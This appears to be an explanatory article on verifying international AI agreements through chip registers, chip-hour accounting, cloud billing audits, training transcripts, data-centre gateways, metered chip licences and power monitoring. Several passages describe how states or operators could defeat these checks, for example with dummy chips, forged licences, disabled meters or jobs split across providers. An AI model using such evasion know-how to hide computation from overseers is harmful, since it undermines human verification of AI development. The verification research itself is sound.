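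Governments have accepted similar risks before. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The largest AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites, so a register would reveal less about them than about small or military sites. For sensitive sites, the draft would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. This concession is reasonable, but it would give a rival less assurance about the sites it is most likely to suspect.

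A state could also hand over its register in sealed form. For each entry, it would publish a code that revealed nothing about the entry and could not later be matched to a different one. When inspectors drew an entry at random, the state would reveal it, and they would use the code to check that it had not changed since the code was published. If satellite images showed a suspicious building, the state would have to reveal the entries for that address or admit that there were none. The other entries would stay secret, but inspectors could not search the whole register for patterns, such as one chip entered at two addresses.

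Daley calls the general aim "filterability". Inspectors should learn whether a state is complying through a channel that separates this answer from all other information, and the state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He cites work that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile state. He also wants rival governments to test methods together before they negotiate, as seismologists did for the later nuclear test ban. The seismologists' work took two decades, so he proposes much shorter rounds for AI.

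Checks on the chips themselves raise the same fears. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for tracking features, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. Joint testing of the designs could help, because neither side is likely to trust a location check that only the other has examined.

None of these measures can make a government want an agreement. Daley assumes that each government would value early warning of what the other is building. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has a reason to refuse even a register that reveals almost nothing else.

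### A complete list of chips

Even a complete and accurate register would not record how the chips were used. If the 540,000 chips in the example were H100s, they could have completed about 67 training runs of 10^26 operations during the year, or been used all year to answer customers' questions. The register would list the same identities, owners and addresses either way.

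## Can the use of a chip be measured when nothing is used up?

If an agreement only caps how many chips a state may own, a register of the chips is enough to check it. Most proposals also restrict what the chips do, for example by banning training runs above a certain size, so inspectors need a second account that records how the chips' time is used.

In compute accounting, inspectors calculate how much work a site's chips could have done over a period, usually in chip-hours (one chip available for one hour). They then check that declared work and verified idle time together account for that capacity. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, if they account for a high enough share of it, no room is left for a large undeclared job. The method covers only chips the inspectors know about.

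### A month at one data centre

Suppose inspectors examine a site with 10,000 H100s for 30 days. In that time the operator trained one model with 100 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, the training took 4.2 × 10^24 operations, or 2.95 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of the chips' rated 16-bit speed. Apart from the rule of thumb and the rated speed, the inputs are invented.

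| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Training the declared model | − 2,950,000 |
| Answering customers' queries | − 3,100,000 |
| Experiments and failed runs | − 250,000 |
| Verified idle time, including repairs | − 500,000 |
| Unexplained | 400,000 |

The unexplained hours are 5.6 per cent of capacity, or as many as 556 chips provide in a month. At the same speed, they would be enough for 5.7 × 10^23 operations. At this rate, two months of unexplained hours would exceed the strictest proposed limit on a training run, 10^24 operations, but reaching the loosest limit, 10^27, would take 146 years.

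Unaccounted-for chip-hours resemble material unaccounted for (MUF) in nuclear accounting. Missing plutonium still exists, and a later inspector may find it, but nobody can go back and measure last month's chip-hours again. However, a site can't stockpile chip-hours either, because capacity left unused in January can't be used in February. The results of computation do last, so a developer can save a partly trained model and continue next month. Small remainders can therefore add up to one large run, much as a thief can take plutonium a few hundred grams at a time.

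Every line in a material balance has a measurement error. For chips, the capacity is known almost exactly, and most of the uncertainty is about how many chip-hours the declared work needed. If inspectors believe that a competent operator would have reached 45 per cent of the rated speed, the declared training accounts for only 2.62 million chip-hours, and the unexplained remainder grows from 400,000 to about 730,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming.

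The same paper recommends that inspectors assume high efficiency, so that a cheater can't gain spare hours by working faster than expected. But under that assumption, an honest operator with slow software can't account for all the hours its chips ran. The paper suggests that inspectors help such operators speed up their programs, and concedes that this would transfer technology to a rival.

An unexplained remainder would not prove a violation, but inspectors could ask for an explanation, examine more of that site's work, or in extreme cases demand that the operator switch the chips off during an investigation.

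Inspectors also have to check the idle hours, because a "broken" chip might be a dummy standing in for a real one that is working elsewhere. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had sent servers to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas with the right serial-number stickers (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Inspectors should therefore check that idle chips can run. An electricity meter on each server, protected by seals and cameras, can then record when they are used.

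### What cloud companies already record

Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, so they already have much of the data for such an account. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing these records, and think the US Commerce Department could introduce the audits in about a year. The audits would check whether foreign cloud companies comply with any future limit on how much computing they may sell to particular customers.

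The cloud company would gather its bills and the logs that show which chips each customer had and when. It would use these to calculate each customer's operations with the formula given earlier. It would then add up all the jobs, compare the total with the chip-hours it had billed, and report the results twice a year.

Where the company can't measure utilisation, it could use a standard assumption, though that may be too crude for a strict limit. Suppose a customer rents 500,000 H100-hours and the company assumes the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. It would estimate that the customer performed 7.1 × 10^23 operations. If the chips actually ran at 60 per cent, the customer performed 1.07 × 10^24 operations, which exceeds the limit of 10^24, but would not appear in the report.

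A customer could also divide a large job among several cloud companies. To detect this, Avellar and Grunewald want the companies to share warning signs, as financial institutions do for fraud. They rate the audits as moderately effective and acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the companies that supply the records.

Bills are better evidence than logs when the seller and the customer are independent, because both keep a copy and money changes hands. They are much weaker evidence when Google or Meta uses its own chips, and weaker still when a government controls both the seller and the customer. Ansari also says the main weakness of billing data is that they are incomplete, since they don't cover chips that companies run on their own premises.

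Usage data can also indicate what kind of work a customer did. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. The software reached this accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise the work.

### Training records and sampled chips

Inspectors could rely less on the operator's word if developers kept evidence of how they trained each model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which much of the later work builds on, Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file and that practically no other file would produce.

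The developer would keep a training transcript with the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the transcript of the run that produced each fingerprint. If the owner had no matching transcript, the chip had done undeclared work.

Inspectors also need to check whether a transcript is true. They can take two successive versions of the model, repeat the training between them and see whether they get roughly the same result. Suppose the 2.95-million-chip-hour run in the example had 10,000 such segments. Repeating 300 of them, chosen at random, would take about 88,500 chip-hours, which 125 chips could do in a month. As with random checks of a chip register, this would very probably expose a transcript in which 1 per cent of the segments were false.

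A developer might still try to invent a transcript for training that never happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checks that make this harder. Inspectors can require the developer to start from random numbers and use the data in a random order that neither side chose. They can also test whether each intermediate version of the model has memorized its most recent training data, as usually happens. Compute accounting also helps, because a site with few unexplained hours has little spare capacity for making false records.

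Researchers have tested these checks only in limited experiments. The random order also doesn't suit some reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its training data during training. This is a serious gap, since leading developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning.

Answers to customers' questions are easier to reproduce than training, but a repeated answer may differ from the original. Ordinary chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and developers often deliberately add randomness. Using whole-number arithmetic and recording the random choices would remove most of these differences. The paper estimates that storing the questions and answers would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing them. Customers may object to the storage more than the operator does, because the questions can include medical or government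 secrets. The paper suggests keeping the data for only a few days if inspectors find no discrepancy.

Training records contain a developer's most valuable secrets, so the inspectors couldn't take them away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes doing the checks on a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and run the machines, while the operator would control the room around them and limit what left it. In principle, the inspectors could learn only whether the developer had passed or failed.

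### Recording a cluster's traffic

The chips in a cluster constantly exchange data, and recording devices on the cables could collect evidence of what they are doing. A single server can exchange 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the devices could store only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Recording the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but engineers would have to redesign proprietary connections that carry terabytes a second.

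Recording at the edge of the site would be easier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which all data entering or leaving a data centre would pass. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the original data.

Inspectors can later pick any hash and require the operator to deliver the data behind it to a secure facility. The operator can't substitute other data, because the hash wouldn't match. The facility then re-runs the declared work to see whether it produces the same data. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. The design therefore doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

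If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record. One copy of a model leaving the site would be much harder to detect. A 200-gigabyte file is about six millionths of the data that a fully used 100-gigabit-per-second link carries in a month. If all records were the same size, inspectors would need nearly half a million challenges for a 95 per cent chance of picking a record from that file.

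The gateway is meant to stop the results of undeclared computing from leaving the building, but it would not directly prevent the computing itself. Guards would also have to make sure that nobody carries a drive out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team. They leave the re-running to other projects.

### Counting inside the chip

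An H100 already has counters for its operations, memory accesses and power use. Engineers use them to find faults in programs, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a determined cheat.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a stronger version, in which protected software on the chip issues a signed certificate for each job. The chip also keeps a secure count of its certificates, like the numbers in a receipt book, so an owner who withheld one would leave a gap. According to the paper, a capable attacker could probably break the security features of present chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

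### A licence that runs out

The offline licences described earlier could be metered, so that each covers a fixed amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that allows a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or slows down.

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out the steps:

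1. The regulator writes a small file that names the chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock.)
2. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
3. When the chip starts up or exhausts its old allowance, it looks for a new licence in its memory. It checks the signature and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that the owner can't use a licence twice.
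4. The chip adds the new allowance to its meter and counts down as it runs. At zero it stops.

A chip whose clock ticks 1.5 billion times a second would need a licence for about 3.9 × 10^15 cycles to run for 30 days. Cycles measure running time, and the clock also ticks while the chip waits for data, so the licence sets only an upper limit on operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would issue quotas for operations instead, which correspond more closely to a limit on training.

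With either unit, the regulator again has something to issue, track and balance:

closing allowance = opening allowance + allowance issued − allowance spent

Suppose the 10,000 chips in the example began the month with a million chip-hours of unused allowance, and the regulator issued another 7 million. The chips ran for 6.7 million of their 7.2 million hours and were idle for the other 500,000. At the end of the month, their meters should show a total of 1.3 million chip-hours left. Inspectors could read a sample of the meters, much as they weigh uranium to check a closing inventory.

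The regulator could confirm the idle time from the meters, without anyone watching the chips. The meters would not show what the missing 400,000 chip-hours were used for, because a chip uses up its allowance in the same way whether it is answering questions or training a forbidden model. But the regulator could refuse the next licence until the operator explained those hours. Inspectors of uranium accounts have no such power over material already inside a plant.

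The balance is only as reliable as the licences and the meters. Nobody can forge a kilogram of uranium-235, but anyone who obtained the regulator's secret key could issue licences for as much computing time as they liked. Al Ramiah and colleagues name forged licences as a key risk.

An attacker might also try to disable the meter. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the control across thousands of small security blocks, each of which stops essential operations unless it finds a valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, though Ansari points out that they are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof barrier around them.

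The alternative is the sealed enclosure described earlier, known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Its second processor, called the guarantee processor, tracks the main chip's operations and can enforce limits on them. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but anyone who breaks into it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the main chip.

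Chips already sold have neither design. Petrie intends the security blocks for the next generation of chips, and nobody can add transistors to a finished chip. His earlier firmware design uses security hardware that chips already have, so makers could introduce it sooner, but they couldn't introduce it on hidden chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, say that an agreement would need to separately register and manage relevant chips that lack the new hardware.

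### Who would issue the licences?

A government could issue licences within its own country much as it issues permits for dangerous chemicals. Between rival countries, whoever controls the licences can shut down the other side's data centres. Petrie suggests that each licence could require approval from several parties. That would prevent a government from licensing its own forbidden run, but if approval had to be unanimous, any government could stop a rival's chips from working.

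Hardware design raises the same problem. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country that built the guarantee processor could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict a rival's chips. They suggest a jointly developed design, or two processors in every device, one from each side. The device would lock if the two disagreed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to get forbidden work approved, but it might still be enough to stop the chip.

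These objections make metered licences more plausible as a condition of export than as part of a treaty between the United States and China. A buyer who needs the chips may accept a lock that a rival superpower would refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also urges caution with any tool that both checks compliance and punishes violations. A meter that only reported its reading would be easier to accept, but it would leave enforcement to governments.

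### Electricity is used up

The relation between the electricity that chips consume and the work they do is

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

where P is the power in watts and e the number of operations that the chips perform per joule. The integral adds up the work over the period. With the earlier figures of one kilowatt per H100, including cooling and other equipment, and 40 per cent of the rated speed, e is about 4 × 10^11 operations per joule. The site in the example would use 7.2 gigawatt-hours if it ran at full capacity all month, enough for about 10^25 operations.

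The meter measures P but not e, which depends on the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, the clock speed and the temperature. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that the chips' speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes from measurements on Nvidia A100s that power readings alone set only a loose limit on hidden computation, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

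Power readings are more useful for detecting that a large computer is running. Training the open language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The 10,000-chip site would draw nearly seventy times as much. But Ansari cautions that a climate simulation can look much like AI training on a power meter. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

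### An alarm on the supply current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) gives a first indication for a single chip. Kimpson tested whether the pattern of the supply current could show that a chip was doing something undeclared, rather than estimating the number of operations.

In one experiment, a probe clamped around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 sampled the current almost 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in all. The chip's declared work was reading customers' prompts, generating answers and standing idle. A program learned what normal current looked like from recordings of this work alone. It then checked new recordings in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked abnormal.

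In the main test, Kimpson inserted bursts of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes into periods of declared work. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That count includes 47 bursts that began when an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of which was idle time. It raised none while the chip was generating answers, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour.

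Earlier studies used labelled examples to teach their programs to recognise AI training. One program could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, using measurements of electric current. Such programs did worse on some kinds of disguised training they had not seen before. Kimpson's method needs no examples of training, because it flags any activity outside the declaration as suspicious.

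The monitor needs an honest and complete recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out a declared activity, the monitor may raise false alarms whenever the chip performs it. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle period. These false alarms are a nuisance, but inspectors notice them. If the operator trains a model while the inspectors make the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training and later miss it without any sign of a fault. Some incomplete recordings also caused silent failures.

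Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days and regularly test the monitor with training that should trigger it. The test training must resemble the kind inspectors want to detect, because a faulty monitor can miss a subtle case even if it catches an obvious one.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, not that somebody trained a model. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before they draw conclusions. At a site with 10,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 1,100 an hour. One alarm is far too little evidence to establish the true rate, but a usable system would have to combine readings from many chips or tolerate brief alarms.

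The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, less than 1/500 the size of the model in the site example. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapted to the monitor, or a probe shared by several chips. A cloud company that serves hundreds of models would have to record many more kinds of declared work.

### How ready are these methods?

Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means that engineers still have work to do but need no fundamental research. The methods for monitoring use received these ratings:

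| Method | Rating in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Leave out privately run chips |
| Recognising training from usage data | Deployable if operators cooperate, otherwise near-term | Unproven against disguised work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work among companies |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI work | Other heavy computing looks similar |
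| Metering on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have the controls sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

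He also argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof chips. A seal on a nuclear container shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, even though it doesn't stop a thief, and he thinks AI hardware should meet a similar standard. This is a sensible aim for declared sites that inspectors can visit. It helps less with a licence, because a broken seal would not stop a stolen chip from working.

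Until the devices exist, inspectors could learn how chips are used from the people who run them. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sending relevant staff on regular visits to an office the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Governments could set this up without new technology, but it would work poorly against a state that told each employee only a small part of the project and chose people it trusted to keep quiet.
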